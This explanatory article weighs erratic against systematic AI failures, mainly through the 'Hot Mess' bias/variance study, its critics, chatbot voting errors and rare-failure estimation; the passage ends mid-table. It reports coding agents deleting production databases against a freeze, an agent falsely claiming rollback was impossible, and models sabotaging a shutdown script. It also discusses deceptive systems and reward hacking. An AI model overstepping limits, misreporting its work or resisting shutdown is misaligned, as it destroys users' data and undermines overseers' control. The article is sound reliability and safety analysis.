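# How to weigh erratic AI failures against systematic AI harms

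## What counts as an erratic failure and what counts as a systematic harm

AI systems make mistakes when they write software, screen job applicants and answer questions about medicine, law and voting, and these mistakes follow two broad patterns. An erratic failure is a harmful error that is hard to foresee and does not reliably recur when someone repeats the task. A systematic harm comes from an error that goes in the same direction across many cases, so it shows up in totals but seldom in a single case.

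A well-known erratic failure happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes code and runs commands on its own. The system was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live product. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. heise's *Artificial intelligence*, which draws on Lemkin's screenshots, quotes the agent's later explanation that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model produces such text on request. The agent's output also included the false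 claim that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

A hypothetical tool that shortlists job applicants passes 50% of applicants from one group and 48.5% of equally qualified applicants from another. Among a million applicants from the less favoured group, 15,000 lose an interview they would otherwise have had. None of them can tell, because each rejection looks ordinary. Someone can detect the gap only by comparing results across many applications, for instance by submitting pairs that are identical except for the name.

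Three questions separate the two cases:

- Does the error recur on a rerun? A second run of the coding session would probably not end in a deleted database. A second run of the hiring round would show much the same gap.
- Can someone see the error in one case? Lemkin could see his at once. No single application reveals the tilt in the screening tool.
- Do the errors lean the same way? A coding agent's blunders damage different things in different ways. The screening tool's errors favour the same group month after month.

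The Replit case is harder to classify than these answers suggest. Nobody reran Lemkin's session from the same starting point, so calling the deletion erratic is a judgement, and part of the behaviour did recur. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he had posted about it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder who posts as lifeof_jer described a similar incident with a newer model, in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Two incidents are far too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that such agents may have a fairly steady tendency to overstep instructions, even though nobody can predict when they will do it or what damage will result. Whether a failure looks erratic therefore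 depends partly on how narrowly it is described.

The screening tool can also look erratic and still do systematic harm. Its scores may vary randomly, so that the same applicant passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, and still favour one group on average. When the answers to the three questions conflict, the direction of the errors should decide how the failure is classified, because random variation tends to cancel out over many applicants while bias adds up.

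### Three things called "bias"

Much of the dispute over which kind of failure matters more comes from mixing three meanings of one word.

- Statistical bias is the gap between a system's average output and the correct one, whatever its cause. A bathroom scale that always adds a kilogram has it.
- Social bias is unequal treatment of people by group, such as race or sex. It is one possible form of statistical bias.
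- A misaligned goal is an aim that the system pursues consistently and that its makers did not intend. It is another possible source of statistical bias.

The counterpart of statistical bias is variance, the spread of a system's outputs around its own average when the same task is repeated.

Readers of *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) can easily confuse different meanings of "bias". The paper splits language models' errors into statistical bias, which it describes as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal", and variance, which it describes as the source of "industrial accidents". It reports that variance makes up more of the error when models reason for longer. That result bears on how likely a misaligned goal is, but not on whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The models answered exam questions, repaired software and responded to questionnaires about AI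 risk, and none of these tasks compared groups of people.

It is also a mistake to infer a goal from a social bias. An audit can show that a hiring tool favors some groups, but the tool can do this without pursuing any goal. Hägele and colleagues divide statistical bias further, into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. Suppose a firm trains a tool to imitate its past hiring decisions. The tool could meet its training objective perfectly and reproduce every preference in those decisions. All of the bias would then lie in the choice of objective.

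Measuring statistical bias also requires a correct answer to compare against. Unlike an exam question, a single job application usually doesn't have one, so auditors compare groups or matched pairs.

### Random over what?

Whether an error counts as random depends on what researchers vary. In the classical statistical procedure, they retrain a model many times and measure how much the results vary. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one finished model and vary the sampling of its answers and, on some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt. If a finished model makes the same mistake every time but retrained versions of it do not, the classical procedure would count that mistake as variance, while theirs would count it as bias.

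A question about a car wash shows why this choice matters. In February 2026 a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

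In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a version of the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no further instructions and did not get one correct answer. Because the error barely varies between runs, it is statistical bias, though it shows no sign of a goal and does not disadvantage any social group. It still looks erratic to the person asking, because the answer is bizarre and nothing in the model's other abilities would lead anyone to expect it.

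The model's answers look less consistent when the surrounding prompt varies. When Jo had the model write out the situation, task, action and result before its recommendation, 17 of 20 answers were right. When the prompt instead stated that the car was in the driveway, without those four steps, 6 of 20 were right. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the four-step instruction scored 100 out of 100 on its own, but 0 or 6 out of 20 inside the longer prompts of a working product. These are small experiments on a single question, but someone who averaged over all those prompts would report a highly variable model, even though the bare prompt alone would suggest a consistent one.

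Li and colleagues found that the answer to walk to the car wash, which looks like nonsense in isolation, fits a smooth trend across distances. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the car wash placed from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. The preference for walking faded with distance, just as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. Needing to bring the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount, instead of settling the answer at every distance. Six of the seven models switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving throughout because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

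They also found a bias that is much harder to notice. In 100 paired scenarios, one version contained a hidden requirement and a small edit removed it from the other. All ten models they tested acted on the requirement in 12% to 39% of trials where it was absent, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but when the requirement was absent, it still acted on it in 18% of trials. A user who receives needlessly cautious advice has little reason to suspect an error.

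Answers can also vary by user and by model. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on chatbots and elections. Differences between users look like noise in pooled data, but they may be a social bias if they follow the user's politics or language. With models, the worry is that many share the same error. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples of both Gemini and DeepSeek advising the user to walk to the car wash, so a customer who checked one against the other would have taken their agreement for confirmation.

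### Are AI mistakes still weird?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, rather than their frequency or severity. People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Their errors cluster, increase with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have built their checks around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders wrote that language models err at seemingly random times, about equally across subjects, and with the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. A model may understand what makes a product profitable and then "forget what money is". Checks designed for human error will miss much of this. Schneier and Sanders acknowledged some overlap,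 since the wording of a question sways people in opinion polls too.

The argument partly holds for the models of 2026, and its weakest point now is confidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service tasks and on general-assistant tasks such as web research. Stated confidence matches the actual success rate noticeably better in recent models than in earlier ones. Picking out the particular answers that are wrong is a harder test. Models have generally improved at it on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the latest models have become worse.

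The claim of inconsistency has held up better. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off the adjustable randomness in the agents' output where the provider allowed it. Agents able to solve a task still often failed on repeat runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still hurt many models' performance, though the latest models did modestly better.

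AI errors do not seem to be spread evenly over subjects, at least in practical reasoning. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 prompts and found accuracy of 61.5% when the hidden requirement was that an object be present at the destination, and 82% to 93% for other kinds of hidden requirement. The mistakes therefore cluster where few people would think to look. This weakens Schneier and Sanders's proposal to ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. Six of the seven open-weight models preferred walking to the car wash under all six phrasings that Li and colleagues tried.

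### A mixed case: chatbots and voting rules

Some failures can't be classified as erratic or systematic until someone collects more data. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and the figures here come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers had mistakes serious enough to mislead a voter, such as by sending them to vote on the wrong day.

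An error rate of about one in seven can arise in two ways. The AI might answer any given question wrong on one attempt in seven, in which case a voter who asks again will probably get the right answer. Or it might answer one question in seven wrong every time, in which case asking again does not help. Only running each question repeatedly can show which is happening.

Some people can spot an error that others would miss. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anyone with the official calendar could spot this, but a voter who had the calendar would not have needed to ask Claude.

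Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the web version gave similar results.

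An earlier test shows how a pattern of omissions can persist after factual errors are gone. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and none from either in early 2026. That zero rests on 402 answers, nearly all of them about three states, and the October result for ChatGPT is a reason not to read too much into it. Even in early 2026, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of all its answers. Because the candidates it named were real, a voter couldn't tell from the answer that others were missing.

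The incomplete lists therefore belong with systematic harms. The wrong deadlines are a mix of both, and the proportions can't be determined from the headline figure. Whether either problem affects some voters more than others is a separate question about social bias. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines gaps between languages, and the researchers in Hsu's article thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systemic bias.

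### The question of priority

Developers, regulators and hospitals have limited money, staff and attention, so effort spent on one kind of failure is often unavailable for the other. They have to decide how much to put into preventing rare, conspicuous failures, such as a deleted database, and how much into finding small biases that affect millions of people unnoticed. The decision depends on how often each kind occurs, how much harm it does and how much of that harm the effort would prevent. It also depends on how much weight to give the worst possible outcome, and people who disagree only about that may still set opposite priorities.

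## Splitting a model's errors into a consistent part and a random part

Researchers can ask a model the same questions many times and use a standard calculation to split its total error into statistical bias (the consistent part) and variance (the random part). The result is easy to misread because variance can become a larger share of the error just because the model has improved.

### The calculation

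The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same task many times on the same model. Hägele and colleagues, whose *Hot Mess* paper is the main study of this kind, generally used at least 30 runs.
2. Turn each output into a number and average the numbers.
3. Take the gap between that average and the correct answer, and square it. This is the bias squared.
4. Take the gap between each output and the average, square each gap, and average the squares. This is the variance.

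The two parts add up exactly to the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

The variance share is the variance divided by the error. A share of 0 means that every run goes wrong in the same way, and a share of 1 means that the runs are correct on average, even though individual runs are wrong.

The simplest case is a task that a model either passes or fails. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the correct answer is 1. A model that passes with probability p has an average output of p, which misses the correct answer by 1 − p, so the bias squared is (1 − p)². A failed run has a squared error of 1 and a successful run has none, so the total error, averaged over runs, is 1 − p. The variance is the total error minus the bias squared, (1 − p) − (1 − p)², which equals p(1 − p). Dividing this by the total error gives p, so the variance share on a single pass/fail task equals the success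 rate.

| Success rate | Total error | Bias squared | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Suppose the first row describes an old model and the second row its successor. The successor fails a third as often, but its variance share is seven times as high. Someone who saw only the share might conclude that the new model was less predictable. The variance itself did rise between these two rows, but it peaks at a success rate of one half and shrinks as the success rate rises further. By the third row, almost no error is left, and nearly all of the remaining error counts as random.

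Researchers usually test a model on many tasks and divide the summed variance by the summed error. The share then also depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks. For example, a model that always passes nine tasks and always fails the tenth has a variance share of zero, while a model that passes each of the ten tasks on 90% of runs has a share of 90%, even though both are right 90% of the time. If m is the average success rate and V is the variance of the success rates across tasks, the share is m − V/(1 − m). So if two models are equally accurate on a set of pass/fail tasks, the success rates of the model with the higher share differ less from task to task.

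### A survey about intelligence and coherence

The *Hot Mess* experiments grew out of a dispute about how a very capable AI would fail. Many arguments for an AI catastrophe assume that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal consistently. In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He named this the hot mess theory.

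Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as acting on one fixed, self-consistent set of goals. He did not tell any of them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

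This is weak evidence about AI. It records the opinions of a few people with similar training, who largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a clever entity may look incoherent only because people cannot follow its plans. He also acknowledged that raw ability might grow faster than coherence declines, in which case a smarter entity would still get better at achieving its goals.

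A commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected to inferring safety from incoherence. The commenter said the argument depends on the premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. That premise is hard to defend, because governments with contradictory aims have done enormous damage to people with less power.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the theory in terms of bias and variance. The usual story predicted that bias would dominate the behaviour of a superintelligent AI that did something unwanted, while the hot mess theory predicted that variance would. Researchers can measure both without relying on people's opinions.

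### The tasks and the formula

Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, did the measuring in summer 2025 and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. They used five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.
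- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that an agent tries to fix and that unit tests then check.
- Questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to disconnection.
- An artificial optimisation task for small models that the researchers trained themselves.

For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, for 30 runs in total. On SWE-bench they scored each unit test as a pass or a failure, so the pass/fail calculation above applies to each test. For safety questions with free-text answers, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the answers spread. These questions have no single correct answer, so this gives a variance but no variance share.

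A test with 100 samples of o3-mini on GPQA checked how many runs are needed. The overall estimates settled at around 30 runs, though estimates for a single question may need more. An erratic failure that happens once in a thousand runs would almost certainly not appear in so few runs.

For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a probability-based version of the formula. The commercial models were prompted to give a probability for each option. The error of a run is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option, so a confident wrong answer produces a large error. The average answer is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities that each option received across n runs, taking the nth root, and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Bias is the KL divergence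 between the correct answer and the average answer, and variance is the average KL divergence between the average answer and the individual runs.

If a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the correct option a probability of 90% in one run and 50% in the other, the normalized geometric mean is 75%. The error is 0.40, of which 0.29 is bias and 0.11 is variance, so variance makes up 28% of the error. Hägele and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which applies squared error to the probabilities, and found the same general trends.

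### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

The most consistent finding is that the variance share rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated the share for each group. It rose with length on GPQA, SWE-bench and the multiple-choice safety questions. On SWE-bench, where they measured length in actions instead of words, it rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest. Free-text answers to the safety questions also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample of one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked as one of the most variable in the set.

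The difficulty of the questions might explain this pattern. The few errors a model makes on easy questions may come from fixed gaps in its knowledge, while on hard questions it may be guessing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledged that sorting questions by how long the models reasoned also sorts them by difficulty. Improved accuracy can't explain the pattern, because the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer.

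They therefore compared runs of the same question or task, splitting them at the median reasoning length on GPQA and at the median number of actions on SWE-bench. On both benchmarks, the longer half had a much higher variance share than the shorter half, although the two halves had similar average accuracy on GPQA and similar average scores on SWE-bench.

This mostly rules out the possibility that a higher share only reflects a better model, because average accuracy barely moved and so cannot account for a large change in the share. But accuracy on individual questions can change even when overall accuracy stays about the same. Under pass/fail scoring, two halves with identical success rates on every question would have identical shares, so the longer runs must have had a different pattern of successes, with fewer questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. With several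 answer options, their wrong answers may also have been more varied.

The comparison does not show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. On some questions, more answers may look plausible after a long argument than after a short one, whichever model is reasoning. A run may also become long because the model has already made a mistake.

A second experiment makes it less likely that length itself raises the variance share. Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. Accuracy improved, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves, but the companies do not publish how the setting works. The effect of raising the budget was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. A developer therefore has some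 reason to distrust an unusually long run, but little reason to expect that cutting all reasoning short would help.

Longer reasoning also shows no sign of harming a different kind of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event must equal the weighted sum of its chances in each possible situation. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but the models differed in many other ways. When different wordings of the same question drew out more reasoning, the estimates did not become clearly more or less coherent for any model.

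### Larger models make fewer errors of both kinds

The results for model size are much less uniform. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their variance share was lower on easy questions but level or higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. The variance share on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

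The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, called this selective. The random share of Gemma 3's errors fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of questions, and rose only slightly in the fifth.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem. In the experiments on size, each run of an open-weight model produced a single letter and no probabilities. The KL formula cannot take the logarithm of zero, so the code replaces each zero with about one in a trillion. The geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and the formula counts every error as variance, however rare the errors are.

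Graham and colleagues fed invented votes from nine runs into the study's code. The table compares the results with the shares that squared error gives for the same votes.

| Votes for the correct answer, wrong answer B and wrong answer C | Variance share, KL formula | Variance share, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

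Under either formula, a model that is right in eight runs out of nine has a higher variance share than one that guesses evenly among three answers. Squared error separates the cases better, but its variance share still depends on accuracy. Over a whole set of questions, the KL share is close to the number of runs that depart from the model's usual answer divided by the number that miss the correct one. If a weak model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, that question adds only to the denominator. Once a stronger model gets the question right every time, the question no longer adds to either number, and the share goes up.

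Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data. Three of them don't use the correct answer: the entropy of the answers (how widely they spread), how often two runs disagree, and how often a run differs from the usual answer. The fourth is how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families, and they fell on GPQA too.

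These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. On the hardest questions, larger models varied less, but their total error shrank even faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. For an organisation that wants to know whether a larger model will have fewer erratic failures, the amount of variance is more useful than its share. On these tests, a larger model probably would have fewer.

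The random share of error rose most clearly with model size in the artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

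This tells us little about large AI systems. The small models always chose the most probable next symbol, so running one twice from the same point would have given the same path. The variance here is therefore the spread across starting points, not across reruns from the same point. The LessWrong critic also noted that the smallest models missed the target because they lacked ability, and that this kind of bias is not evidence about whether a model tends to pursue some other goal.

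### Averaging removes variance and leaves bias

If errors are random, combining several answers should cancel many of them. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance part of the squared error fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as expected from theory, and the bias part did not change.

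In the pass/fail example, a success rate of 0.7 gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance to 0.021, so the total error falls from 0.30 to 0.111 and the variance share falls from 70% to 19%. More runs cannot reduce the error below 0.09. With a success rate of 0.1, averaging ten runs would reduce the error only from 0.90 to 0.819.

The split therefore shows how much someone could gain from voting or averaging before they use either. Both methods help less with agents, because the effects of one attempt remain when the next begins. If an agent deletes a database in one run, averaging that run with nine in which it didn't will not restore the data.

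### What the critics dispute

Much of the dispute is over what a variance share can show. The LessWrong critic imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its variance share would be close to 100%, but it would hardly ever go wrong, and the high share would not show that it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. The authors replied that they wanted to know what errors look like when they happen, and that developers already work hard to make errors rarer. Their revised blog post separates the type of error from its rate. That describes the measure fairly, but it also means nobody can judge a model's risk from the share alone.

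The word "incoherent" ordinarily describes an agent that contradicts itself or loses track of what it is doing, but in the paper's sense, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. One author conceded that the term had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The same author said the study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run are consistent with each other. An agent could pursue a harmful plan consistently within each run but choose a different plan every time, and its errors would then count as variance across runs.

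The critic also complained that the paper does not account for a deceptive system, one that behaves well until it has a chance to act on hidden aims. Hägele and colleagues answered that such a system would count as bias, since it would consistently reach an outcome its makers did not want. That fits the definition of bias, but the experiments could not have found such a system, because one that behaves well throughout the test adds nothing to the measured bias or variance. The tasks also gave it little to gain. Hägele and colleagues say they saw no meaningful gap between the training objective and the intended one in these tasks, but they worry that where such a gap exists, it could come to dominate the error as models improve.

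Another complaint is that variance lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a danger it could easily have found, or settle a conflict between two principles differently each time. These failures need different remedies. For instance, repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only with the first.

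Some variance may not reflect a fault, and Graham and colleagues single out ambiguity and indifference as other possible causes. They cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority. They also cite a test that forced models to choose which nationality's lives to save. When a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Sonnet 4's wavering over disconnection could have a similar explanation, since the original format gave it only two options.

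The two sides also disagree about why anyone should expect advanced AI to fail erratically. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step leads to the next by some rule, and that very few such systems optimise a fixed goal. They add that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. The critic replies that very few dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves it. Hägele and colleagues accept this and say that every useful property takes work. The remaining question is whether training will make models reliable optimisers before it gives them the right goals, and multiple-choice tests cannot settle that.

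The authors revised their blog post in response to these objections. They now use "error incoherence" in most places, date the "frontier" models to summer 2025, and describe the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. They narrowed a claim that the work "shifts alignment priorities" to one that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its makers wanted. They also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with an item on the limits of the method. The paper changed less. Its later sections use the new term, but the abstract keeps the old one, along with the prediction that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

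### Evidence from newer models

Later studies of newer models measure related things without repeating the full calculation. Graham and colleagues asked 16 commercial models 175 short questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The most recent models tested were Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The questions had clear meanings and either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. A model's answers to a question fell into about 1.06 positions on average, and into a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

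These low figures show that repeated sampling does not always reveal contradictions. We can't conclude from them that the newest models fail consistently on difficult work, because the questions were easy to understand and most of the models that can reason at length had that feature switched off. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and 20 samples would miss a rare one.

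The evidence from agents is more mixed. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of a data-processing system with each of three models. Results varied between runs on only 7 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 21 or 22 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Most of Sonnet's remaining failures happened in all three runs, the opposite of what we would expect from a stronger model under the hot mess theory. With only three runs, however, some of the failures that look consistent may be random, because a task that succeeds one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row.

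*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Llama 3.1 70B. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different sequences of actions across runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Much of this gap reflects task difficulty. Among easy tasks, it shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude, which rarely failed them. These results support treating disagreement between runs as a warning sign, but they show why difficulty is so hard to separate from inconsistency.

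SWE-bench Verified is now a poor benchmark for repeating the experiment. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. A model will tend to pass a memorised task on every run, so the task adds to neither the consistent nor the random part of the error, and the variance share then depends on the remaining tasks.

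Contradictory answers can also come from bias. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) finds that models' estimates for US census tracts are often inconsistent with their estimates for the smaller block groups inside them. To test whether random variation could explain this, the researchers adjusted each model's averaged answers to make them exactly consistent, added back the run-to-run noise, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Noise alone never produced a mismatch as large as the one in the real averaged answers. A user who noticed the mismatch might well call the model erratic and ask again, but averaging more answers would not make the figures agree.

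## Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

Running each task a few dozen times will almost never catch a failure that happens once in ten thousand runs. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing such a failure needs to estimate its rate, often using only a test in which it never happened.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

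(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 100,000 uses a day |
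|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1 |

The actual rate may be far below the limit, since a thousand clean tests are compatible with anything from no failures a day to 300. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million.

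Some older industries have targets too strict to confirm by testing alone. In their work on agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, confirming it by testing would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. They note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. That is hard to do for a language model, because many of its failures surprise even its developers.

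The rule also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. A tester who runs 50 prompts 20 times each has 1,000 results but has learned about only 50 prompts. If the system always fails on 1% of the prompts users send, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 is among them, in which case repeating them would never reveal the problem.

Multiplying an agent's error rate by the rate at which a second model misses errors can underestimate how often both fail, because they may fail on the same tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against this calculation in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model is assumed to miss one error in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a combined rate of one in a million. If the second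 model actually misses half of the agent's errors, the combined rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful throws away useful information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a specified bad behaviour when the model is sampled once. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 will usually pass a single test, but a developer who knows the number can see that the query is dangerous. The method has six steps:

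1. Collect a set of test queries, such as 1,000 different attempts to obtain instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest values, because most of the risk often lies in the worst queries.
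4. Convert each of the ten values into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries. For 100,000 real queries, the relevant point is the score that only one query in 100,000 exceeds.
6. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel shape. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores log S = aψ + b, where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, so the score of the worst query in n rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold.

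In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000 and the tenth highest is one in 10,000. These are roughly the highest probabilities to expect in 1,000 queries and in 100 queries, respectively. A tenfold increase in queries therefore raises the highest expected probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which shrinks the exponent to three-quarters of its size. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by three-quarters again. For simplicity, this example draws the line through two points instead of fitting it to ten.

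| Number of queries | Size of the exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
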